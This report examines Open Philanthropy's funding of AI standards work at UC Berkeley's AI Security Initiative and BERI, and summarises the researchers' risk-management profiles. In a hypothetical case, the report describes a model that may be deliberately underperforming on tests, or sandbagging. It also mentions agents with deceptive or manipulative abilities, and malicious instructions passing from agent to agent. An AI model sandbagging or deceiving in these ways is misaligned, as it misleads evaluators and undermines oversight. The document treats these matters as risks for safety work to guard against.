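# Open Philanthropy's funding of the AI Security Initiative at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity

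## What did Open Philanthropy fund at Berkeley, and how much did it pay?

Between July 2021 and February 2024, Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker, gave $1,468,000 for work on artificial intelligence (AI) standards at and around the University of California, Berkeley. An AI standard is a published set of practices for organizations that build or use AI systems. It covers which risks they should look for, how they should test for them, and who should decide whether a product goes ahead. Many standards are voluntary. A central one in the United States is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, released version 1.0 in January 2023. The Berkeley researchers wrote more detailed guidance to go with it, mainly about very capable models and very severe harms.

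Open Philanthropy made three pairs of grants. One grant in each pair went to the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC), the UC Berkeley research center that houses the AI Security Initiative. The other, always much larger, went to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit separate from the university, for what Open Philanthropy called "related work".

### The funder and the grantees

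Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025, recommends grants, and the foundation Good Ventures supplies most of the money. The University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025) reports that Open Philanthropy has given more than $4 billion since 2014, in fields including global health, biosecurity and AI safety. The six Berkeley grants make up less than 0.04% of that total.

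CLTC is mostly a cybersecurity center. The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation paid $15 million over 60 months to create it, according to the foundation's *UC Berkeley* (2014). The center's best-known work has little to do with AI. It helped start a network of clinics in which students give free digital security help to nonprofits and city governments, and it runs scenario exercises on what digital security may look like in 2030.

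Open Philanthropy's grants paid for one part of the AI Security Initiative's work. The initiative dates from 2019, according to UC Berkeley's *Program Director, AI Security Initiative (5219C)*, a job advertisement from early 2026. Its staff study how to anticipate and measure the risks of AI, write guidance for developers and policymakers, hold workshops, and take part in the bodies that draft standards. With the CITRIS Policy Lab, another University of California group, they also run the AI Policy Hub, a fellowship for graduate students that CITRIS announced as a joint venture. The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity's 2023 annual report, *An Eye on the Future*, also describes a project with Washington's state government on the state's use of generative AI.

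Jessica Newman directed the program in 2023, when that report covered her work. She had earlier been an AI policy specialist for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, according to CNAS's *Jessica Newman*. Nada Madkour, who holds a doctorate in cybersecurity, succeeded her sometime between February and August 2026. Bay Area Science's *Introducing the Agentic AI Risk Management Profile* (2026) still listed Madkour as a senior researcher for an event on February 11, and the university planned to start reviewing applications for the director's job on March 17. By August, Madkour was using the title of director in her online profile, *Nada Madkour*.

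BERI helps university research groups that work on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Much of that help consists of employing people. BERI's then deputy director wrote in *BERI is Hiring* that all its employees and contractors work in the groups it supports, except the few who run the organization (elizabethcooper, 2024). By April 2026 BERI counted more than 115 active collaborations in 15 countries.

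### The six grants

| Date | To CLTC | To BERI | Pair total | CLTC's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | $25,000 | $300,000 | $325,000 | 7.7% |
| April 2022 | $20,000 | $210,000 | $230,000 | 8.7% |
| February 2024 | $200,000 | $713,000 | $913,000 | 21.9% |
| All | $245,000 | $1,223,000 | $1,468,000 | 16.7% |

The amounts are those Open Philanthropy published for CLTC and BERI in 2021, 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures' *Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity* (2021) gives the date of the first award, and its *Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity* (2024) and *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2024) give the dates of the last two.

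Open Philanthropy gave more than three fifths of the money in February 2024, when CLTC received ten times as much as in 2022 and BERI about 3.4 times as much. In 2021 and 2022, CLTC's funding was for "the development and implementation of AI standards", and BERI's was for AI safety standards that might reduce risks from advanced AI. In 2024, the stated purpose for both was developing risk management frameworks and analyzing AI standards. Open Philanthropy called the two early payments to CLTC gifts and the 2024 payment a grant. American universities usually treat a gift as money without contractual deliverables, so the 2024 payment may have been a more formal arrangement, but Open Philanthropy published no terms for any of the six payments. It also didn't say how long each payment was meant to last, so spending per year can't be calculated reliably.

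The initiative had been running for about two years before the first of these grants. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* lists every grant the funder had made up to late 2020 at least partly for its effect on AI governance, and none of the 37 entries is a grant to CLTC or BERI. Open Philanthropy did give UC Berkeley $1,111,000 in December 2019, but for machine-learning research led by Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley* (2019). Any account that dates Open Philanthropy's support for the AI Security Initiative to 2019 is therefore probably two years too early.

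There is no known grant for this work from 2025 or 2026 under the name Coefficient Giving. This is weak evidence that the support stopped, because funders often announce grants months after making them and may never announce some.

### Why BERI received most of the money

Open Philanthropy did not explain why five-sixths of the money went to BERI. The most likely reason is that BERI employed people who did much of the work.

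The clearest case is Anthony Barrett, the lead author of the initiative's main guidance documents. On the title slide of a talk in October 2023, Barrett (2023), in *Future Proof?*, gave two affiliations: visiting scholar at CLTC's AI Security Initiative, and senior policy analyst at BERI. His publications show only the first side of this. Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022), in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, put all four authors under UC Berkeley. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, likewise placed both Barrett and Madkour at the initiative. (A profile, in this vocabulary, is a document that adapts a general framework such as the AI RMF to one kind of technology or user.)

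In late 2022, BERI advertised for assistants to help with the profile that Barrett was planning with his Berkeley colleagues (*Research Assistant for AI Standards Development*, 2022). The assistants would report to Barrett in his BERI role, work remotely for 20 to 40 hours a week, and earn $30 to $50 an hour. BERI expected to hire two people part-time and had money for about a year. Two assistants at 20 hours a week would have cost between $62,400 and $104,000 in wages over 52 weeks. BERI's April 2022 grant of $210,000 could have covered that and left at least $106,000 toward a senior analyst. The advertisement does not name the funder, so the timing and amounts only suggest that the grant paid for these jobs.

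Open Philanthropy had used BERI this way before. A $705,000 grant, whose text survives in a copy on Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, included a year's support for machine-learning researchers whom BERI hired to work with a different Berkeley group, the Center for Human-Compatible AI. In its description of an October 2023 grant to BERI, also reproduced on Longterm Wiki, Open Philanthropy said that BERI offers research groups services that are hard or impossible to get through normal university channels. Remote, part-time jobs funded for one year seem like the kind a university would be slow to fill.

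There is less evidence about the later staff. Tech Policy Press' *Nada Madkour* describes Madkour, before she became director, as a non-resident research fellow and senior AI standards development researcher at the initiative. Her colleagues Deepika Raman and Krystal Jackson were also listed as non-resident at the February 2026 event. The title could mean that another organization paid them, but neither listing mentions BERI.

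The initiative's researchers received at most $1,468,000 from these grants. They may have received less, because the announcements of the BERI grants name neither the AI Security Initiative nor any person, and BERI may have spent part of the money on administration or on people elsewhere. Only $245,000 is known to have gone to CLTC. Of that, Open Philanthropy named the initiative only for the $45,000 it gave in 2021 and 2022. For the $200,000 it gave in 2024, it named only the center, though the grant's purpose matches the initiative's work.

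### The other funders

Open Philanthropy's early grants were small by the center's standards. A month before its first $25,000, the Hewlett Foundation gave CLTC $40,000 to redesign its website, according to Hewlett's *UC Berkeley* (2021). In 2026 the university offered a new director $130,000 to $170,000 a year, so $25,000 would pay for about two months of that salary. Hewlett's *UC Berkeley* (2023) records a further $300,000 in May 2023 for twelve months of general support, which is more than CLTC received from Open Philanthropy over the three rounds.

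In its 2023 annual report, CLTC thanks Hewlett, Google, Craig Newmark Philanthropies, the Omidyar Network and the Future of Life Institute, among others. Open Philanthropy is not on the list because none of its grants to CLTC fell in that year. But CLTC also describes the first version of the profile as the work of a team of initiative researchers under Barrett, without mentioning BERI. Someone reading only the annual report would not learn that Barrett also held a post at BERI, an outside nonprofit, or that BERI had Open Philanthropy's money for AI standards.

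The initiative has also had its own funders. The Future of Life Institute's *University of California at Berkeley* describes a grant for the AI Policy Hub. The next director's job, as advertised in 2026, included spending a fifth of the time raising money from major donors and foundations, which suggests that the program lacked secure long-term income. So CLTC as a whole clearly did not depend on Open Philanthropy. The standards work may have depended on it, since the BERI grants were large compared with the cost of a few researchers, but outsiders can't tell how much without the project's budget.

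BERI had a broader range of funders. EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* lists its income up to July 2022 as more than $7 million from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; more than $3.3 million, roughly a fifth of the total, from Open Philanthropy; and at least $6.7 million from others.

### Funding and independence

The 2022 guidance paper, which offered NIST draft text on catastrophic risks, is the document most firmly linked to the grants. Barrett and colleagues state in their acknowledgments that Open Philanthropy funded the work, but they do not say which grant paid for it or whether the money came through CLTC or BERI. The version with this statement is dated February 23, 2023, a year before the last pair of grants, so the money must have come from the 2021 funding, the 2022 funding or both, unless Open Philanthropy made another grant that it never announced.

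The same acknowledgments list 23 people who commented on earlier drafts, including Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance. He therefore had influence over whether the project would get more money. Authors who hope for a renewal have a reason to take such a reader's comments more seriously than the others'. A larger round of grants followed in 2024.

That is far from enough to show that the funder shaped the text. Neither side has published what Muehlhauser wrote or what the authors changed in response. The authors collected comments through an online form that asked reviewers whether the draft was clear enough to use, whether it fitted existing standards and regulations, and whether publishing it carried a low risk of harm. They took responsibility for any remaining errors.

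Open Philanthropy probably influenced the research more by choosing whom to fund than by editing the work. It said in 2020 that it looked for AI governance work likely to reduce catastrophic risks, and a funder with that aim will tend to pick researchers who already share the concern. Some of the initiative's direction clearly predates the money. In 2020, Newman published case studies of how organizations had tried to put AI principles into practice, and the 2022 paper is also about turning principles into usable steps. The source of its emphasis on catastrophe is less clear. That emphasis matches the interests of both Open Philanthropy and BERI, and it is unknown whether the initiative would have focused on catastrophe as much with other funding.

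The funding has modest practical consequences for a reader of the paper. The research is openly sponsored, so praise for it from Open Philanthropy or its staff should not count as an outside opinion. The same caution applies to CLTC's corporate donors. Google pledged more than $20 million to the network of cybersecurity clinics that CLTC co-founded, and Meta was a partner in the center's scenario project. Both companies develop the kind of models that the initiative's guidance addresses, and Barrett and colleagues name Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's LLaMA 2 as examples in the 2025 profile. Those gifts were for other programs, but if they influenced the standards work at all, it was presumably toward lighter demands on developers.

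## Why would a funder worried about catastrophic AI risk pay for standards?

Open Philanthropy published almost no explanation for funding standards. It came closest when it announced the first two BERI grants, saying that AI safety standards "may reduce potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". The 2024 announcements, *Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity AI Risk Management Frameworks* (2024) and *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative AI Risk Management Frameworks* (2024), omit even that. All six grants belonged to its program on potential risks from advanced AI, so they presumably had the same aim. None of the announcements includes a forecast, a goal or a measure of success.

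Anyone who wants a fuller rationale has to infer it from what Open Philanthropy's staff wrote about AI governance in general, and that inference could be wrong about these grants.

### What the funder wanted from AI governance

Muehlhauser's account of Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants, written in late 2020, some months before the first Berkeley grant, is the best guide to the funder's reasons. He said the program aimed to improve outcomes from "transformative AI", meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The definition doesn't require human-level intelligence. In his worst-case example, the United States and Russia automate parts of nuclear command and control with a few narrow systems, which cause an accidental nuclear war.

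He listed four kinds of work that the program tended to fund:

- research on how AI may develop, and on which policy goals would help
- research and advocacy for the few goals the funder already favored, such as better methods for gaining high assurance in advanced AI systems
- building the field, for example through scholarships and career advice
- training and advice for governments, companies and others

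Standards fit the second and fourth kinds best. A standard can specify what evidence of safety a developer should collect, and the Berkeley researchers were in effect advising a government agency. Muehlhauser also expected much of the money to go to immediate, tractable problems, whether or not the grantee cared about transformative AI. Writing NIST's framework was one such problem. Barrett and colleagues assumed that NIST might lack the resources to write detailed guidance on catastrophic risks for the first version, and they offered to draft some. This gave a funder a cheap way to fill a gap while NIST was still writing the framework.

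Muehlhauser's example of success also involved outsiders drafting for a government. In 1991 the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a study of the security of Soviet nuclear weapons. The researchers briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, and one researcher, Ash Carter, helped draft the law that followed. By 2013 the resulting program had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. Muehlhauser used the story only to show that work on governing a technology can have very large effects. He did not expect most grants to do as well, and described the funder's approach as "hits-based giving", which accepts many failures for the sake of a few large successes.

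### The risk of doing harm

Hits-based giving works well when failed grants achieve nothing but less well when they backfire, and Muehlhauser thought grants in AI governance were unusually likely to backfire. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or it might shift AI development to countries with lower safety standards. He used the term "sign uncertainty" for cases like this, where the funder could not tell whether reaching a policy goal would be good or bad in the long run.

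He used a $1 million grant to illustrate how a risk of harm lowers expected value. The grant has a 60% chance of doing nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit, so its expected value is (0.6 × 0) + (0.4 × 100) = 40 units, at $25,000 per unit. If the chance of doing nothing were 40% instead, and the other 20% were a chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected value would fall to (0.4 × 0) + (0.2 × −100) + (0.4 × 100) = 20 units, at $50,000 per unit. Halving the original grant's chance of success would lower its expected value by the same amount. If the chance of harm rose to 40% and the chance of success stayed the same, the expected value would be zero.

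Muehlhauser did not apply this arithmetic to standards. Standards would help if they spread the habits of careful developers to careless ones. But in the comments on a forum post, *How technical safety standards could promote TAI safety*, a skeptic who appears to be Chris Leong warned that standards could slow the most responsible developers and let a developer that ignores them win the race to build artificial general intelligence. A commenter who works on standards replied that the leading developers would be under more public scrutiny than the rest and would want to be seen taking part.

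*Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) made an early and detailed case for standards. BERI paid for the report two years before Open Philanthropy funded BERI's own standards work. Cihon acknowledged that international standards make an industry more efficient, which could draw in investment and speed up a dangerous race. But he argued that this would happen anyway, because companies were already writing standards for commercial reasons, so people concerned about safety should join in.

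Voluntary guidance probably carries less risk of harm than regulation, because a company that finds it too costly can ignore it. In Muehlhauser's terms, it turns some of the chance of harm into a chance of no effect. If all 20 points shifted from harm to no effect, his second grant would be worth 40 units again. But guidance that companies can ignore is also less likely to succeed, so the case for funding it depends heavily on whether anything would make companies follow it.

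### How voluntary guidance can gain force

Barrett and colleagues described the AI RMF as part of "soft law", meaning norms and practices that developers have reasons to follow even though the law doesn't require it. The argument has four steps.

An agency publishes guidance. NIST can't compel anyone to use the AI RMF, but its name gives companies, customers and courts a common reference.

Some companies then adopt the guidance. In *Seeking (Paid) Case Studies on Standards*, Karnofsky (2023), a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, suggested that a company may agree with the guidance, want good publicity or a defense against lawsuits, face pressure from staff and investors, or hope that its competitors will follow. Backing out after announcing compliance is embarrassing, and lying about compliance is risky even without audits, because a whistleblower could expose the company to claims of consumer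 or securities fraud. Karnofsky took the point about lying from farm animal welfare standards. His piece is the closest thing to a public argument for standards from someone so close to the funder. He wrote it between the second and third rounds of Berkeley grants, and in it he offered to pay for studies of other industries with Open Philanthropy's money.

In the third step, courts and insurers start to expect what careful companies already do. A court deciding whether a developer was negligent has to determine what reasonable care would have been, and it can use a well-known framework to do so. An insurer could do the same before selling a policy. Barrett and colleagues cite NIST's Cybersecurity Framework as the precedent, quoting NIST's statement that profiles based on it can be "strong artifacts for demonstrating due care". That is NIST's opinion of its own guidance, and they cite no court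 ruling or insurance policy, so this step is plausible but not demonstrated.

Finally, legislators copy the guidance into law or refer to it there. The European Union is doing something similar with formal standards. Companies that follow the standards European bodies are writing for the EU's AI Act will be presumed to comply with the act, according to *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025). If guidance gets this far, it again becomes uncertain whether it helps or harms, because companies can no longer ignore a rule that turns out to be harmful.

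Cihon had found that companies will spend a lot on standards under the right pressure. Certification under ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, could cost more than $100,000 per facility, yet there were over 360,000 certifications in 171 countries in 2017. He added that the standard had clearly not solved the larger environmental problems, and he expected similarly limited results for AI.

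### Objections to standards

Voluntary standards may be followed only by companies that are already willing. Cihon saw this as a problem of incentives. Companies adopt a Wi-Fi standard because their products are worth more when they work with other companies' products. A safety standard is more like a pollution limit, because the company pays and others benefit, so someone outside the company has to reward compliance or punish noncompliance. He thought this pressure would be weakest for basic research, which is far from any sale to a customer.

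Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards and found that adoption of international AI standards was generally low. Several advanced AI companies, including OpenAI, were largely absent from the committees that write these standards because they had little tradition of taking part and little reason to start. The case study was about fairness in language models, so the results may not fully apply to catastrophic risk. But companies' incentives to deal with catastrophic risk seem no stronger, since much of the damage would fall on people who are not their customers.

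Even full compliance with a standard might not make an AI system safe. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's request, *Seeking Paid Case Studies on Standards*, objected that nobody yet knows how to show that a very powerful AI system is safe. A member of the European committee writing standards for the AI Act addressed this in another comment on Karnofsky's post, saying that if experts can't agree on how to verify a system, the standard will offer no route to compliance and the developer may be unable to sell the system. This can prevent a sale only where the law requires compliance with the standard or an equivalent, because a developer can sell a system without following voluntary guidance.

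A standard can make weak safety practices look adequate. Karnofsky's example was credit ratings. Agencies certified bonds as safe, and institutions that were supposed to be cautious relied on the ratings and took on too much risk. A developer could likewise point to a completed risk assessment after an accident. This is more tempting if compliance serves as a legal defense, as in the soft-law argument. Barrett and colleagues tried to write guidance whose use an auditor could check, even where no one could yet measure the risk. An audit would catch a company that skipped the process, but not one that followed it and reached the wrong conclusion.

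The objection about speed is the hardest to answer. Roberts and Ziosi report that ISO standards take 18 to 36 months to write, and developers update large models far more often. NIST does not need international consensus, as ISO does, but it was not especially quick either. It published a concept paper for the AI RMF in 2021 and version 1.0 in January 2023. The Berkeley researchers wanted their proposals for that version to remain usable for ten years.

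Roberts and Ziosi concluded that the traditional standards bodies should write general standards for management and process, which go out of date slowly, rather than try to standardize the frontier of AI. They would leave detailed tests to faster groups such as industry consortia and government AI safety institutes. This partly supports the Berkeley project, since risk management guidance is mostly about process. But it also counts against the project's work on catastrophic risk from the most capable models, a new and disputed subject of the kind Roberts and Ziosi would keep out of formal standards.

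Cihon seems to have reached a similar view. A commenter on *How technical safety standards could promote TAI safety*, who is almost certainly Cihon because he refers to "my initial report", wrote that standards rarely influence the leaders in a field and mostly spread their good practices to everyone else. He still favored standards as a precursor to regulation, and he named Barrett's work with NIST as a model of how one person could bring safety expertise to standards bodies without taking up much of other researchers' time. Another commenter did not expect standards to solve the problem of aligning AI with human intentions, but thought they could steer research and provide something to monitor under international agreements.

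Other defenders put more weight on standards. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) says they are widely seen as a precondition for developing and deploying frontier AI safely. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), however, called AI standards "incomplete and immature" compared with those of similar industries, and warned that this could make the EU's act expensive to comply with and unevenly enforced. This immaturity gives a funder reason for doubt, but also an opportunity, because early drafts are easier to influence. Karnofsky noted that in animal welfare, the first version of a standard may matter most because later revisions tend to keep roughly the same level of ambition.

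On balance, the arguments support modest funding for standards. They give good reason to think standards could improve ordinary practice, but much less reason to think standards would restrain a leading developer against its will.

### The funder's strategy in 2025 and 2026

Open Philanthropy made at least one other grant of this kind, giving $200,000 to the AI Standards Lab for AI standards and risk management frameworks. The announcement is undated, and its wording is nearly the same as in the announcements of the 2024 Berkeley grants.

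Standards have had a small place in the funder's later statements. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025), Berger and Oehlsen grouped the funder's work under visibility into what AI systems can do, safeguards against the worst outcomes, and the capacity of people and institutions to respond. They mentioned standards once, citing the standards work of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium, as an example of useful private governance. They also said they were typically skeptical of regulation that would do little about worst-case risks. The Berkeley group's attention to catastrophe would therefore count in its favor compared with more general standards work.

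Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (October 2025) lists some of the funder's successes from its first ten years in the field. It includes tests for dangerous capabilities, research on controlling AI systems and several training programs, but not standards or the Berkeley grants. Later that year, in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, the head of the funder's AI governance team named some gaps that it wanted new organizations to fill, including security software, incident reporting and technology for verifying treaties. Standards were again missing, possibly because groups such as Berkeley's were already working on them.

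Standards work remained eligible for funding. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed on January 25, 2026, listed "technical safety and security standards for AI developers" as one of five examples under one of its six subject areas. Applicants had to have a plausible strategy for reducing catastrophic risk, which the Berkeley announcements don't explain. Coefficient Giving usually preferred to start with grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year and ideally wanted other funders to support smaller projects. CLTC's first grant of $25,000 would have been far below that range, though its combined 2021 grants might have qualified.

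Since then the funder has been moving staff toward projects it seeks out itself, and its giving has grown greatly. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from around September 2026, reports $352 million in AI safety commitments in August alone. The six Berkeley grants total about 0.4% of that. The statement does not mention standards, so they now look like work the funder is willing to support but not a stated priority.

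The same statement suggests one possible reason. Its author, who leads the AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking, thinks transformative AI may arrive within the next few years. A formal standard begun today could take up to three years to write, so it might come too late. This is less of a problem for guidance already published, such as the AI RMF.

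## What did the researchers produce?

The researchers wrote three main documents for AI developers: guidance on catastrophic risk in 2022, a profile for general-purpose AI models in 2023, and a profile for AI agents in 2026. All three build on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Barrett and his co-authors name Open Philanthropy as a funder in the 2022 guidance and in the latest version of the general-purpose profile. It is unclear whether the grants paid for any of the work on agents.

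### The structure of the AI RMF

NIST divides the management of AI risk into four functions:

- Govern: the organization sets its policies and decides who is responsible for what.
- Map: it identifies the risks of a system in the setting where people will use it.
- Measure: it tests the system for qualities such as safety, security, privacy and fairness.
- Manage: it decides which risks to avoid, reduce, transfer or accept, and whether to go ahead at all.

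Each function has numbered categories and subcategories, which describe results the organization should reach. Under Map 1.5, for example, the organization determines and documents how much risk it will tolerate. A companion Playbook suggests ways to reach these results. The functions apply throughout a system's life, so a team that finds a new problem while measuring may have to go back to mapping.

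The framework covers AI systems of every kind, so it can't go into much detail about any of them. Version 1.0 says that where catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organization can manage them, but it doesn't explain how a developer can tell when it has reached that point. Barrett and colleagues thought NIST had mostly discussed such risks as a challenge for the framework and had given little guidance on what to do about them.

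### The 2022 guidance on catastrophic risk

Barrett and colleagues wanted NIST to be able to copy their recommendations straight into version 1.0, so they set ten criteria for each one. A recommendation had to be clear, small enough to draft quickly, and usable at the main stages of a system's life. It had to rest on published practices, fit existing standards and the risk management that companies already did, and not impose unreasonable costs. It also had to help NIST do what Congress had asked, and to stand alone so that NIST could reject it without losing the others.

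If nobody could measure a risk, the test of measurability required only that a company could document how it had looked for the risk and what it had done. This allowed the researchers to write about events that have never happened and whose probability nobody can estimate well.

Guidance on four subjects passed: misuse, catastrophic risk, human rights, and how to report risks to people outside the company without helping attackers. The part on misuse borrows the term "abuse case" from cybersecurity. An abuse case is a way that an attacker or an ordinary user could cause harm with a system, on purpose or by accident. Under the guidance, developers should look for abuse cases at every major stage and at least once a year. Security staff should take part, and sales and marketing staff should help find beneficial uses that the designers didn't plan.

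For catastrophic risk, the researchers adapted a scale from SP 800-30, NIST's guide to assessing information security risks. It has five levels of impact. A very low impact is negligible, a low one is limited, and a moderate one is serious. A high impact is severe or catastrophic, and a very high one involves several severe or catastrophic effects. The researchers kept NIST's wording almost unchanged, but they extended "the Nation" to "the Nation or society as a whole" and added factors that could lead to catastrophe:

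- failures that happen together across critical services, because the services depend on the same system
- other effects that build up across society, such as the same bias affecting a large part of the population
- many dangerous uses beyond the intended one, or an ability to help improve AI systems themselves
- goals that the designers specified badly, such as a short-term measure that stands in for what they really want

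The scale is easy to adopt because many organizations already know it, but it distinguishes poorly between severe harms. An accident that kills one person is rated high, and the collapse of a country's power grid could be too. For the most general systems, the researchers suggested also estimating impacts in numbers, such as possible deaths, to show when one scenario is thousands of times worse than another.

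The researchers proposed later work on several subjects that failed the tests, including how to measure whether a system's behavior matches its designers' intentions, how general its abilities are, and how far it could improve itself. The January 2025 profile still lists all three for future versions. Control and self-improvement are central to many arguments about AI catastrophe. The tests made the guidance practical, but they also excluded some of the questions that a funder worried about catastrophe would most want answered.

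The researchers' largest proposal for later work was a separate profile for general-purpose AI. They sorted AI systems into a few very large models, the narrower products that companies build on them, and the many small systems unrelated to them. A profile could put most of the burden on the developers of the large models, very little on companies building products, and none on everyone else. The idea had a precedent in NIST's cybersecurity profiles for problems that cut across industries, such as ransomware. The Berkeley group later wrote the profile itself.

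### The Profile for general-purpose AI

Version 1.0 appeared in 2023 and version 1.1 in January 2025. Barrett and colleagues wrote it mainly for developers of the largest models, including those that release their models openly and those that keep them for internal research. They added advice to most of the AI RMF's subcategories and picked out nine steps as the minimum for anyone using the Profile. In roughly the order that a developer would meet them, the steps are:

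1. Take responsibility for risks that the developer is better placed to assess or reduce than others are (Govern 2.1).
2. Set thresholds for unacceptable risk (Map 1.5).
3. Identify foreseeable uses, misuses and effects on people (Map 1.1).
4. Consider whether the model could lead to severe or catastrophic harm (Map 5.1).
5. Use red teams, which try to make the model misbehave or reveal dangerous abilities (Measure 1.1).
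6. Track important risks, including those that nobody can measure yet (Measure 1.1 and 3.2).
7. Apply controls throughout the model's life, such as independent audits and staged release (Manage 1.3, 2.3 and 2.4).
8. Report risks to users, regulators and others (Govern 4.2).
9. Check all of these again before each major decision to go ahead or stop (Manage 1.1).

Suppose a company called Larkfield plans to train a language model with 20 times the computing power of its last one. Only Larkfield can test the model during training, so it takes on that job rather than leaving it to its customers. Before training begins, it decides never to release a model that could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. It also adds a margin of safety, as the Profile advises for models that may have unknown abilities, so it will stop if a model gets close to that threshold.

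Its staff write down likely uses, such as tutoring and programming, and likely abuses, such as fraud and propaganda. They also learn that hospitals and electricity companies want to build on the model. One flaw could then cause failures at all of them at once, so the staff record this as a possible route to catastrophe.

Barrett and colleagues advise developers to increase training compute only in steps, for example by no more than three times, and to test after each step. Larkfield therefore trains and tests versions with 3 and 9 times the old model's compute before it trains one with 20 times. Large models can gain abilities that nobody deliberately taught them, and a developer that notices the early signs of such an ability has a better chance of dealing with it.

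At 9 times, the red team finds that the model can correct some mistakes in a procedure for growing a dangerous pathogen. This falls within the safety margin, so Larkfield stops scaling up until it has a safeguard that survives further testing. The team also suspects that the model is "sandbagging", or deliberately doing badly on some tests. They can't measure this, but they enter it in a risk register and must revisit it at the next decision.

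Once a later version passes, Larkfield offers it to a small group through its own servers and watches for abuse. It doesn't release the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because it could never recall them or shut down other people's copies. Under the Profile, it should consider releasing them only after a long enough period of restricted access without substantial harm. Larkfield publicly explains the risks and why it chose these controls, but shares sensitive security details only with auditors.

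The weak point is the threshold, which Barrett and colleagues say should reflect widely held views of what is unacceptable as well as the company's own appetite for risk. They want it to rule out risks with a "substantial probability" of catastrophe that the developer has not adequately reduced, but the company must decide what counts as substantial. A cautious developer and a reckless one could therefore follow all nine steps, get the same test results and make opposite decisions.

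The Berkeley team didn't think voluntary guidance was enough. *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems*, their Tech Policy Press article introducing the Profile, called for mandatory standards with criteria for unacceptable risk, and for regulators with the power and resources to enforce them. They presented the Profile as a contribution to those standards.

The researchers made some of their advice firmer over time. In 2022 they suggested that developers "consider" setting risk thresholds, increasing compute in steps and testing after each step. In version 1.1 they dropped "consider" from all three. Their example of an unacceptable system in 2022 was an AI agent that could cause physical harm, for instance by controlling a robot, and might have the wrong goals. By 2025 it was an agent that could do physical or psychological harm through abilities such as manipulation or deception.

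Much of the Profile draws on what leading companies were already doing. OpenAI, for example, published a list of possible misuses of GPT-2 in 2019 and later ruled out certain uses of GPT-3. This makes it hard for other developers to call the advice impractical. Following it would also require fewer new practices from the leading companies than from other developers, much as Cihon expected of standards in general.

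Barrett and colleagues also tested the guidance retrospectively on existing models. For version 1.1, they repeated the test with newer models and published it separately from the Profile. Such tests can show whether the guidance makes sense for a real model, but not whether a developer would have acted differently because of it. Several of the nine steps are also hard to judge from public documents. A company may set a threshold or decide against a training run without announcing it, and the Profile allows developers to keep some security details private. A missing document might therefore mean that a company skipped a step or only that it didn't publish the result.

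The acknowledgments in version 1.1 list two funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also supports work on existential risk. They don't specify the amounts or the grants. The February 2024 grants for "AI risk management frameworks" fit the timing and the subject, so they probably paid for some of the work. The authors also thank about 100 people by name for comments. Muehlhauser, who commented on the 2022 guidance, isn't among them.

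CITRIS's *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics* calls version 1.1 the first annual update, but there is no known version 1.2. Parts of the text dated quickly. Version 1.1 cites reporting requirements in a US executive order that the government revoked on January 20, 2025, the same month the update came out. It also predates the final version of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, and its examples of leading models date from August 2024. The nine steps have aged better because they depend little on any particular law or model.

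### The Agentic AI Profile

In January 2025 Barrett and colleagues put off detailed guidance on AI agents, meaning systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. They thought too little was known about how agents worked in practice. One of their examples was an early Anthropic tool for operating a computer, which still had trouble scrolling and dragging. They advised great caution in the meantime.

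The initiative published its Agentic AI Profile in February 2026. Five of its six authors had worked on version 1.1, but Barrett was not an author. The profile came out two years after Open Philanthropy's last known grant for this work, and neither of the two outside accounts discussed below mentions a funder. Without better evidence, the grants shouldn't get credit for it.

PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), an article in the advertising trade press, describes how the researchers sort agents into six levels, from L0, where a person directly controls the system, to L5, where the user only observes. For the top two levels, they call for emergency shutdown, full activity logs and tightly managed permissions.

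If Larkfield turned its model into an agent that orders supplies for hospitals, the earlier Profile would help it test the model. The new Profile also covers the agent's access to email and payments, and its dealings with other agents. One agent may invent a fact that a second accepts and a third acts on. A malicious instruction can spread from agent to agent like a computer worm. Because agents that are safe alone may be dangerous together, the researchers want developers to test them together as well as separately, and under bad conditions such as partial system failures.

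The researchers assume that a capable agent may not be trustworthy, so they recommend giving it only the access it needs, checking its plans before it acts, and requiring human approval before it communicates with outsiders. Automated systems would watch routine actions, staff would review unusual or high-stakes ones, and a senior committee would handle the most serious. Some of these measures conflict with other aims. Full logs help investigators, for instance, but can also become a form of surveillance, so the researchers advise companies to record only what they need, encrypt it, and limit how long they keep it.

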